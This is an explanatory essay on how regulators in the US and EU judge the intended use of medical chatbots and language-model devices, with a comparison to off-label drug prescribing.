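Workshop delegates treated disclaimers and wording as important signals when they discussed intended purpose in general terms. But when they assessed a specific product, with its functions and likely users spelled out, they relied mostly on what it did. The MHRA's programme report concludes that assessments are more reliable when they consider the whole product. This weakens the case for judging a chatbot by its terms of use, although the evidence comes from discussion at one workshop, not a controlled comparison.

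Delegates considered a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" insufficient. They thought a product's actual function and risks should ultimately decide whether it is a medical device. They wanted makers to build in technical limits, for example by restricting answers to a set list of uses, turning off diagnostic answers in nonclinical tools, or sending users to a professional when they describe something dangerous. They also advised against names such as "Clinical Companion" for nonclinical products.

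But they saw that strict guardrails could backfire. If Nu refuses to explain a blood test, the patient can paste the same result into a general-purpose chatbot without that limit. The regulated or carefully limited product then loses a user, and the patient gets an answer from a product that nobody has assessed for the purpose. The MHRA's account doesn't estimate how often this would happen, but it is at least plausible, since a chatbot is free and takes only seconds to reach.

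The workshop delegates recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, so that patients rely on regulated sources. The delegates included companies that would benefit from this, and it is not the regulator's policy. It isn't among the four main recommendations in the MHRA's programme report, which include clearer guidance on intended purpose and better accountability for health products that fall outside device law. The MHRA also has no authority over products that don't qualify as devices.

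Even a willing developer would find the recommendation hard to carry out. Delegates could not agree on where wellness advice ends, and a general chatbot would have to make that distinction in millions of conversations. A chatbot that refused too much might fail to warn a parent to call an ambulance. If it refused only explicit requests for a diagnosis, people could get much the same answer by asking what usually causes a set of symptoms.

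### When advice to a doctor falls outside device law

Who uses the software can matter more than the advice it gives. Under US law, some software that helps professionals make clinical decisions isn't a medical device. To be excluded, the software must meet all four conditions that the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The FDA issued this nonbinding guidance on January 29 to replace a version from January 6.

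1. It doesn't analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern of measurements such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians use, such as symptoms, a single lab result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a healthcare professional's decision and isn't intended to replace or direct the professional's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

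A program that gives a doctor a list of possible causes of a child's sore throat, along with the relevant guidelines, could meet these conditions. It would fail the first if it also examined a photograph of the throat, and the third if it gave its recommendations to a parent instead of a doctor. The FDA states that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, but under other policies it chooses not to enforce the rules for some software that it considers low-risk.

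Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance had argued that it imposed conditions without a basis in the statute. The revised guidance relaxes one of those conditions. On the FDA's reading, software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the third condition, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program might offer a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable. How improbable they are depends on the patients as well as the program, so the same function might qualify in one clinic and not in another.

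The FDA also considers urgency. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble for a doctor to consider may escape enforcement, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours doesn't. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when there is little time to think. A parent with a feverish child at midnight may also be in a hurry, and often has neither a doctor's medical training nor the colleague a doctor might ask.

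For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe the data behind their software so that clinicians can judge whether the data represents their own patients. It also recommends that makers name any groups for which performance is untested or highly variable. A clinic could use this information to reweight test results by type of case. For a program that applies one kidney-disease guideline, the description might take a page. It would be far harder to write for a general-purpose model, whose training data covers nearly every subject.

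### UpDoc, a narrow use of a language model

A language model can be part of a device with a narrow purpose. On December 23, 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. Clearance means the agency found the app substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that the company announced the clearance in June 2026 and called UpDoc the first FDA-cleared product of its kind to use language models that talk to patients.

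A patient tells the app, by voice or text, about blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and missed doses, and the app replies with instructions on insulin. The instructions follow an individual plan from the patient's healthcare provider, which includes how to adjust the dose, according to Innolitics (2025), which reproduces the FDA's records. A fixed algorithm, not the language model, calculates the dose, and the model handles the conversation, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

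This division makes the product much easier to test than a chatbot for general health questions. Physicians disagreed about the right answer for ChatGPT Health's asthma case, but with UpDoc the provider's plan determines the right answer. A tester can give the app a set of readings and check whether its instructions match the plan. The model can still make mistakes in the conversation, such as recording a spoken "115" as "150", so that the algorithm correctly applies the plan to the wrong number, but the tester knows to look for that error and can count how often it happens.

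The evidence doesn't apply to other uses of the same model. If UpDoc's language model also answered questions about chest pain, the insulin tests would provide almost no evidence about those answers. The company describes a broader platform for building clinical AI agents, but the FDA's summary covers insulin management under a provider's plan, as the law firm McGuireWoods points out.

### What a label gives a tester

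A label helps a safety claim most by defining a population to test on. Testers following UpDoc's label would recruit adults with type 2 diabetes who have an insulin plan. For the imaginary sore-throat label, the population is children aged 5 to 15 whose parents describe the symptoms. The tester can then look up how common strep is in that age group and make sure the test includes enough early or unusual cases.

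Even a clear statement of intended use doesn't specify how often each kind of use occurs. TORTUS's statement allows consultations in any specialty, so it covered both the company's simulated consultations, which leaned heavily toward infections, and a week of real use, in which heart and circulatory conditions were the most common category. To weight the results correctly, the company had to count the kinds of consultations its customers were having.

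A label also doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. UpDoc has restrictions that help keep people to its intended use, because it is available only by prescription and needs a provider's plan before it can recommend a dose. The sore-throat chatbot has only the wording of its label. Suppose its advice is dangerously wrong in 1% of conversations about children aged 5 to 15, but one conversation in five is about a toddler or an adult, for whom nobody has tested it. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, and rewriting the label wouldn't narrow that range unless it changed how people used the chatbot.

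## Whether a general-purpose model can have an intended use

UpDoc's maker built a product for a chosen purpose, helping people adjust their insulin. The developer of a general-purpose model trains the model first and then offers it for almost anything customers want to do, so a statement of its intended use is either too broad to test or leaves out much of what people do with it.

Developers tend to define a model's intended use through a usage policy that lists what customers may not do, and everything else is presumably intended. Such a list is a reasonable way to forbid building weapons, but it is nearly useless as a description of test conditions, because "everything except diagnosis" includes recipes, tax questions and a parent asking what usually causes white spots on a child's tonsils.

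*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes an FDA discussion paper that lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use among the risks of generative AI. Makers of medical software have traditionally tested a representative sample of its inputs and outputs, but the FDA writes that for generative AI the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

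### Telling a model to stay within its label

A narrow label would be more useful if the model's output stayed within it. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether written instructions could achieve this. They told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as a decision-support tool in a doctor's office. They also told the models that the FDA had not authorized the tool as a medical device, so it could only support a healthcare professional's decisions and could not replace or direct the professional's judgment, for example by naming a specific treatment in an emergency.

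Each model then received three requests. The first was about preventive care for a hypothetical patient. The second described an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose, depending on the clinical setting). The third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. With five settings and five repeats, each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request. The researchers then repeated all the requests after adding 48 examples of device and non-device advice, copied from FDA guidance. The table gives the share of answers that broke the rules by offering advice that would make the software a device.

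| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

GPT-4 had already broken the rules in every emergency without the plea. The examples didn't help in emergencies either. The zeros for preventive care also need some qualification, because with the rules alone, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice in 4 of its 25 answers, then replaced the text with an apology and a refusal. That looks more like a separate filter than a model following its instructions.

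The answers that the label forbade were often the right ones. Many told the user to call emergency services, start CPR or give naloxone, the antidote to an opioid overdose. Weissman and colleagues write that all the models' suggestions were clinically appropriate, but their table of selected recommendations lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. The study is therefore much better evidence about whether models stay within a label than about the quality of their advice.

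The percentages are a poor guide to current products. Five emergencies are a small sample, however often the researchers repeat them, and both models are now very old. Weissman and colleagues also accept that other prompts might have worked better. A company can add filters that check each answer, or keep the important decision away from the language model, as UpDoc does with the insulin dose. But the experiment does show that a paragraph of instructions is not proof that a model will stay inside its intended use, so somebody has to measure whether it does.

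### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health for fairly specific purposes. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an article by two Harvard students, these include understanding test results, preparing for appointments and exploring wellness strategies, using health records the user uploads. OpenAI says the product should support medical care, not replace it, and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

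The students argue that ChatGPT is a medical device anyway under the US rule on objective intent. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT health questions. The students write that if OpenAI leaves out guardrails that would stop people from seeking a diagnosis, that omission is an intentional feature of the design.

The point about guardrails is too broad, since it would also turn search engines and general chatbots with no health branding into medical devices. Neither stops people from looking up their symptoms. The better argument concerns what OpenAI advertises. Someone who uploads a blood test and asks what it means is using ChatGPT Health exactly as advertised. As with Numan's coach, a useful answer may come close to a diagnosis, so the label excludes something that the advertised use tends to produce.

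If the disclaimer stands, the missed emergencies in the Mount Sinai triage test fall outside the intended use, and a safety claim limited to that use doesn't have to account for them. If the FDA rejected the disclaimer, OpenAI would need evidence that the product is safe for people deciding whether to go to the hospital. The chatbot would give the same people the same answers in either case. For now the disclaimer stands by default because, according to MedTech Dive, commercial chatbots don't fall under the FDA's oversight.

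### The finished product as the thing to evaluate

One way out is to stop asking what the model is for and ask only about the product. This is the approach in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the discussion paper that Eglovitch quotes, which the agency released on August 18, 2026. The FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance, proposes no change of policy, and takes no position on whether the agency would need new legal powers. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed commentary by a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, quotes its central principle. The agency would evaluate "the final user-facing device", as configured for real use, and not the foundation model alone. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies build on.)

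The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that prompts, retrieved documents, guardrails and the interface all affect how a device performs, so a foundation model's benchmark scores are unlikely to establish that a device built on it is competent. Microsoft's diagnostic results support this, since the same model had different scores and costs under different setups.

The FDA would judge the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent software gives information, such as a heart disease risk score, without recommending anything. At successively higher levels, the software directs the user to do something, acts under a clinician's supervision, and acts alone.

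| What the software does | Less severe consequences | More severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts on its own | Prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Several details close loopholes that a chatbot maker could use. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make a directive answer less directive. A chatbot can begin with general information and gradually move to telling the user what to do, so the FDA would look at realistic conversations as a whole. The FDA also counts needless alarm as a harm, so a chatbot can't score well by telling every user to go to the hospital. A function may count as riskier when patients use it, because they are less able to check the answer.

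The paper also proposes ten benchmark elements, and one of them, scope maintenance and boundary adherence, is the kind of test that Weissman and colleagues' results suggest is needed. Testers would try to push the device outside its purpose with adversarial prompts, hidden instructions, emotional manipulation and long conversations that gradually change the subject. The desperate intern scenario would suit this test well. A device that refuses too much also fails, so it can't pass by declining every difficult question.

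A safety claim can be much stronger if it rests on measurements of how well the model keeps to its scope, rather than only on a written statement of that scope. The imaginary sore-throat chatbot could make dangerous mistakes in anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8% of conversations, because one conversation in five falls outside its label. If it turns away 95% of the conversations outside its scope and wrongly refuses 2% of those inside it, then out of every 1,000 conversations it answers 784 inside the scope and only 10 outside it. At the tested rate of 1%, about 8 of the 784 would contain dangerous mistakes. Even if all 10 of the others went wrong, the rate would be about 1.8% of all 1,000 conversations. However, 206 people would leave without an answer, including 16 whom the product was built to help, and the calculation assumes that none of them comes to harm as a result.

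Someone has to define the boundary of intended use before anyone can test it. This is easy enough for an insulin app or a sore-throat chatbot. For ChatGPT Health, a tester would have to decide whether answering "what could be causing this rash?" breaches the scope or whether declining to answer is over-refusal. The maker's disclaimer supports the first answer, and its advertising arguably supports the second. A general assistant with no health branding has hardly any boundary, since the finished product is about as general as the model.

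The FDA may never reach that question for most chatbots. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't settle which functions are devices, how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing risk classes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, also objects to the order of the questions, because a maker derives the pass mark for a test from its design requirements, and the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary so much.

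Even the record of approved devices is confusing. The FDA had already cleared UpDoc when a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device. Perhaps the agency doesn't count a product whose language model only handles the conversation. If so, in the best example of successful scoping, the general-purpose part makes none of the dosing decisions.

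### What the product maker knows about the model

A company that builds on someone else's model may know little about how that model was trained or where it tends to fail. The FDA has suggested a Foundation Model Device Master File to address this. The model's developer would send the agency confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their own applications with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the agency has in mind information such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different patient groups, and commitments to announce updates.

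The idea has a precedent in drug regulation. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared it in MedTech Dive to a company that makes gel capsules. The company may not want to share its recipe with the drug company that uses them, but the FDA needs to know what is in them. The comparison works better for confidentiality than for safety. A capsule does one thing, and its recipe largely determines how it behaves, but a full description of a language model's architecture wouldn't let the FDA predict how the model will answer a question about asthma.

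For that reason, having a file would not mean the model was approved for any use. Device makers would still have to show independently that their products are safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The file would also be voluntary, and the FDA asks what would make it useful when model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer that earns most of its money from coding and office work may not want to reveal its training data for a few medical device makers. The commitment to announce updates is probably the most valuable item on the list, because device makers can test for many other faults without the developer's help but need to be told about a change before they can test it.

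### Separate duties for models in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* quotes the Act's definition of intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". That definition is hard to apply to a model with no particular purpose, so the Act also gives developers of general-purpose models duties that don't depend on intended purpose.

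These developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, so the Act requires part of the disclosure that the FDA's master file would leave voluntary. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs to this group.

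Regulating the model makes most sense for dangers that don't depend on its stated purpose, such as help with making a pathogen. The model duties do much less for the child with a sore throat. They may give the maker of a pediatric app better information, but they set no standard for how often a chatbot may miss a serious illness.

So the question of purpose comes up again for the system, and a usage policy can strongly affect the legal answer. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, argues in the CEE Legal Matters article that designing a system for a high-risk use is different from merely not preventing that use. A provider could rely on this distinction unless its own documents mentioned high-risk uses. Regulators might reply that a provider whose policy permits such a use acknowledges it as one of the system's functions. The Act also has a provision on supervising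 general-purpose systems that can be used for at least one high-risk purpose, which suggests that a system's capabilities matter to some extent. Some providers have responded by forbidding high-risk uses in their license terms.

If a customer ignores the prohibition, responsibility may move to the customer. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. In the article's example, Microsoft forbids the use of Copilot to screen job applications, and one employee of a customer does it anyway. The customer might then have to meet risk management and data governance requirements that its managers don't know about, or face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls the provisions a "massive time bomb". An amendment has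 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

This arrangement gives companies a strong reason to watch what their employees do, but it has an obvious weakness as a way to make a general-purpose model safe. The customer usually knows less about the model than the developer does and has less money to test it. When a parent at home ignores the policy, there may be nobody to take over the responsibility, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from a deployer's duties. The developer has excluded the use, but the model still answers the parent's question about the sore throat.

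A usage policy can also divide one product into several. The CEE Legal Matters article considers a hypothetical in which OpenAI lets only a few large clients use ChatGPT to screen job applicants. It suggests treating their version and the general one as different systems with different purposes, because imposing the high-risk rules on everyone else would be disproportionate. This seems sensible for a safety claim, provided that more than a contract separates the versions.

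### Licensing a model like a doctor

Medicine already licenses doctors to treat a very wide range of illnesses without testing them on every one. Innolitics reports that the FDA paper makes this comparison with AI and cites two proposals from 2026, one by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in JAMA and the other by Patel and Blumenthal in JAMA Health Forum. According to Eglovitch, the paper cites two recent studies that argue generative AI is too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current device rules. The studies propose replacing those rules with a system modeled on medical training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic reevaluation and public reporting.

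A researcher named Bressman has proposed a similar plan that includes rigorous training before release and supervision during use, according to a news story reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Bressman presents it as an alternative to current FDA pathways and argues that clinicians already widely use these tools, which get no real oversight.

A general tool can be licensed even though it will face questions nobody listed in advance. An examiner can test it on a sample from a curriculum, and a good result is evidence about how it would do on the rest. This is a strong answer to the complaint that a broad label can't be tested.

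Exams work for doctors partly because human abilities tend to come together. A doctor who can recognize meningitis will almost certainly also notice that an asthma patient is getting worse. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, recognized every textbook emergency but usually missed the asthma emergency, at least by the original physicians' standard. It would have gotten full marks on an exam built from textbook emergencies. Examiners could add more asthma cases, but they wouldn't know beforehand where the next gap was.

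A doctor's license is also only one of several controls on what a doctor does. It belongs to one person, who has spent years under supervision. A board can suspend that person, and a hospital decides which procedures they may perform. A US license generally permits a family doctor to do heart surgery, but no responsible hospital would allow it. Much of the scoping in medicine therefore happens after licensing, through hospital privileges and professional judgment. When a parent uses a chatbot at home, no hospital restricts what it does and no senior colleague supervises it.

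Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes the FDA's own approach as competency-based, but the agency would borrow the exam without issuing a general license. It would choose the tests for each device according to the device's intended use and risk. The ten benchmark elements cover safety, clinical skill, performance across different conditions and groups, and, for software that acts through tools, safe planning. After the benchmarks comes what the FDA calls clinical confirmation, for which it lists five methods in order of rigor:

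1. Run the device on records of real patients.
2. Run it in a live clinic with its outputs hidden from those providing care.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its work on real cases.
5. Carry out a prospective study.

The early steps would already help with the case-mix problems in written vignettes. The actors would help with a different problem, since they can show whether the device asks about a symptom the patient forgot to mention.

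An exam also needs a pass mark. Digital Health Insights reports that the paper suggests many devices could be compared with a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care. Innolitics notes another option, the median clinician. Wilson Sonsini describes two further questions that matter more for consumer products. The FDA asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care people would get without it, which might be a long wait or no care. It also notes that testing the person and the software together may be the right approach. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people using a chatbot did far worse than the chatbot did alone, so a license based on the model's own answers could be badly misleading.

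### How new the problem is

Some lawyers doubt that medicine needs a new system, and the disagreement is clearest in an exchange about the EU's Medical Device Regulation. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) call the usual process "forward-walking". The maker states the intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimates the risks, reduces them, and then monitors the device. If the initial statement is wrong, the later steps are unreliable.

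In one thought experiment, a tool helps family doctors decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. The doctor uploads an X-ray and notes, then types a request. The intended patients are 40 to 85 years old and have common symptoms of the disease. One doctor asks for a report on suspected cancer, as the maker expects. Another asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess. The tool then starts to distinguish among abscesses, cancer and other diseases, which extends its use to patients with any kind of lung disease. On this view, the intended use emerges from the conversation, so the maker can't treat it as a fixed starting point.

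Reducing one risk can also create another. Suppose evaluators find that the tool invents symptoms that aren't in the patient's notes, and the maker retrains it to be more accurate. The retraining may cause changes elsewhere in the tool's behavior that a risk analysis limited to lung cancer would miss. Onitiu and colleagues therefore propose that makers start with the tasks people may actually give the model, then work back to the risks and the statement of use.

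Smith and Price (2025), in *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, argue that the gap between what a product can do and what its maker intends is not new. Doctors already prescribe drugs and use devices off-label, and companies extend drugs from a small first market to much larger ones. Regulators have long argued about where their authority over products ends and a doctor's judgment begins. Smith and Price also doubt that anyone can separate a language model's foreseeable uses from its actual ones. They warn that trying to cover so many possibilities in advance could make regulation unworkable.

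A hypothetical tool that covers 20 lung conditions, four age groups and three kinds of user has 240 combinations to test. By the rule of three, showing that its failure rate is below 1% in each combination would take about 300 tests without a failure, or 72,000 tests in all. That is expensive but possible for a tool that deals only with lungs. A general chatbot has no comparable list of conditions and users, so the same calculation can't be done for it.

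Onitiu and colleagues also use the term "intended use" too loosely. Under EU law, the maker's own materials determine a tool's intended use, so a doctor who types an unexpected request is using the tool off-label, not giving it a new intended use. But the problem in their example remains. An ordinary cancer detector can't answer a question about an abscess, so the doctor finds out at once that it is the wrong tool. The language model answers questions about cancer and abscesses in the same confident prose, and nothing on the screen shows that it hasn't been tested on abscesses.

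Smith and Price concede that language models may be broader than earlier products and that their intended uses are harder to define. Their comparison is most persuasive when a professional is in charge, as in the lung cancer example, because the rules on off-label use assume a doctor who takes responsibility for the choice. It is less useful in the example of the parent. They expect substantial monitoring to be necessary, with hospitals and health systems doing much of the work, and don't claim that existing rules will be enough.

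Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the device industry trade group AdvaMed considered the FDA's current powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. Lenz takes a position close to AdvaMed's on the 2026 paper, writing that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that most of the premarket ideas seem to fit existing processes. That is probably true of a product like UpDoc, whose maker can state what a correct output is.

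### The comments on the FDA's paper

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments. Much of the disagreement was about who should be responsible for a product with such an open-ended purpose.

Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance. They argue that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, also asked for manufacturer accountability, along with measures that would help manufacturers, such as supervised trial programs and plans that let them make certain updates without a new application (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

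The providers' argument is strong for faults in the software but weaker for faults in how people use it. A developer can find out that its model misreads spoken numbers, but a hospital is better placed to notice that its night staff have started using a note-taking tool to choose antibiotics. Smith and Price expect health systems to do much of this work, a burden that provider groups are trying to avoid.

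Physicians also have a professional interest in the licensing idea. The American Medical Association favors risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation, according to an AMA press release. In June 2026, a resolution before the association called for it to study the licensing of autonomous AI and its effect on the profession, according to a second Awesome Capital story (2026). One delegate insisted that AI should augment physicians, not replace them. That distinction would be much harder to maintain if a model could hold something like a medical license.

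Business groups are more worried about what will trigger the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, health systems and developers of foundation models, supports using the two axes to think about risk. But it objects that neither manufacturers nor reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a product on them. It fears that a small difference in how a product is described could bring a much heavier burden, leading companies to design around the category lines instead of the dangers. It agrees with the FDA that "talk to your doctor" changes nothing, and asks for positive criteria with worked examples.

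The Chamber also opposes treating a function as riskier just because a patient uses it. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The distinction is fair, and the FDA's axes already allow for most of it. But the Chamber's test depends on whether there are adequate safeguards between the output and a clinical decision, and someone deciding alone often has none.

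The Chamber favors judging competence by intended use. It wants makers to show how a product performs on specific tasks under defined conditions, and it rejects claims of generalized "competency" because they imply humanlike abilities. This standard is right for a narrow device, but it is the hardest one for a general-purpose model to meet. A developer that followed it could make safety claims only about a few well-tested tasks, not about the rest of what its product does.

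Companies can also avoid the question by staying out of regulated uses. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work. General chatbots still answer medical questions, though. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not anyone markets them for health. Such oversight would cover the parent's question about a sore throat, but the FDA probably could not impose it alone, because US law defines a medical device by what it is "intended" for.

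## Off-label use in medicine and its counterpart in AI

Some people will use a product for purposes its label doesn't cover. The FDA approved trazodone in 1981 to treat depression, but Americans mostly take it to help them sleep. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for it in 2019, at least 85% of them for something other than depression. These prescriptions are legal, but experts disagree about whether the drug works for insomnia. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against using it for insomnia, while two systematic reviews concluded that it is effective.

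Smith and Price pointed to off-label use as evidence that medicine already copes with products that can do more than their makers intend. How much this should reassure us about chatbots depends on how well medicine copes and whether the same protections exist when a parent asks a chatbot about a sore throat.

### Off-label use and its neighbors

Off-label use is easy to confuse with several other problems that need different remedies. The examples below use the imaginary sore-throat chatbot, whose label covers children aged 5 to 15.

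| Problem | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Off-label use | A parent asks about a two-year-old | Test the chatbot on toddlers, or turn them away |
| Malicious use | Someone asks how to make a child ill without a doctor noticing | Refuse, and perhaps close the account |
| Accidental misuse | A parent enters the temperature in Celsius when the form expects Fahrenheit | Redesign the form |
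| Expansion of functions | The maker adds a feature that examines photographs of the throat | Assess the new version |
| Performance drift | The advice gets worse after an update, or goes out of date | Retest regularly |

Like the maker, an off-label user usually wants a useful answer and may well get one, so it would be a mistake to treat all off-label use as abuse.

Off-label use can also develop gradually while the product stays the same, so a regulator that looked only for new features would miss it. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of software that the FDA cleared to notify a physician when a brain scan may show a stroke. The software only moves a scan up the queue. But if doctors notice that its alerts are usually right, they may start to treat an alert as a diagnosis, and the habit could become standard care before anyone has studied it.

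### Free prescribing and restricted promotion

A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective for its intended uses before selling it, according to the FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*. A doctor may then prescribe the drug for other uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (2019) notes that the FDA has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine, and that the label gives the doctor no dosing instructions or warnings for those other uses.

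Off-label use of medical devices works in much the same way. Davis (2024), in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, gives the example of a stent approved for patients who have had repeated strokes because of narrowed arteries in the brain. A doctor may put it in a patient without that condition, and the device doesn't need a new approval as long as nobody has modified it. But the doctor has a duty to understand the product and to have a sound scientific reason for using it, and a patient who is harmed can sue for malpractice. State medical boards, which license doctors, can also discipline them.

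The manufacturer has much less freedom. The statute doesn't expressly ban promoting off-label uses, but the FDA treats such promotion as evidence of misbranding. Companies may still give doctors some scientific information about unapproved uses. If a company follows the recommendations in the FDA's January 2025 guidance, the agency doesn't intend to treat that information alone as evidence of a new intended use, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*.

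This division of roles makes sense because a doctor can judge whether an unusual treatment suits one patient, while a company that profits from every sale has a reason to recommend it to everyone. A chatbot combines the two roles, since the company's product both encourages the use and gives the advice. If a parent asks whether a chatbot can assess a rash and it replies "Of course, send me a photo", the reply works much like promotion, even if the terms of use exclude diagnosis.

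### Reasons for tolerating it

Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug off-label because the patient has no approved treatment. Researchers have historically kept children and pregnant women out of drug trials for safety reasons, so many labels don't cover them. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites a large outpatient study in which 62% of children's visits led to an off-label prescription, and an estimate that doctors use 50% to 75% of cancer therapies off-label. Off-label use is common for rare diseases too. Doctors also prescribe off-label when an approved treatment has failed or when they have reason to think another drug might help.

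Labels also lag behind the evidence. A company can apply to add a use, but Pharmaceutical Executive explains that this is uncommon because the extra trials are slow and expensive and the drug is already on sale. Kadiyala and colleagues show how weak the incentive can be. Americans spent about $195 million on trazodone for insomnia in 2019, roughly ten times the $19 million that the paper estimates a trial for FDA approval typically costs. But a trial that found no benefit would cost the manufacturers most of their sales, and a favorable one might mainly attract competitors, since trazodone is generic.

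A chatbot developer faces a similar choice. If millions of parents already ask its chatbot about sore throats, a careful study might bring in few new customers, and it could reveal a problem or oblige the company to acknowledge a medical use. The study would probably cost less than a drug trial, though, at least if it only graded the chatbot's answers.

### How common it is and what harm it does

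*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) gives the best-known estimate of off-label prescribing, but its data are from 2001. It used national data that matched prescriptions with diagnoses. The sample was 160 drugs, made up of the 100 most used and 60 chosen at random from other commonly used medications (Dartmouth Medical School, 2006). About 21% of use was off-label, and 73% of that had little or no scientific support (95% interval 61% to 84%). About 15% of all use therefore had neither FDA approval nor good evidence. The off-label rate varied greatly among drugs, reaching 83% for gabapentin, an anticonvulsant.

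A newer estimate depends heavily on the definition of off-label. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analyzed about 1.6 million prescriptions that US households reported between 2016 and 2021. When they counted a prescription as on-label if the patient had any condition on the drug's label, 25% were off-label. When they required the label to list the condition the patient was taking the drug for, about 44% were. For example, a trazodone prescription that someone with depression takes only to sleep would be on-label under the first definition but off-label under the second.

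Blankart and Lichtenberg also checked for contraindications, conditions that the label gives as reasons not to use a drug. They found one in 54% of prescriptions, and only 33% both matched a condition on the label and avoided every contraindication. The 54% may be too high, because they matched drugs to fairly broad disease codes. But even a patient with the right disease can be outside the label for another reason. Similarly, a chatbot user can ask a permitted question but still be outside the intended use because the question is about a child with an unusual medical history.

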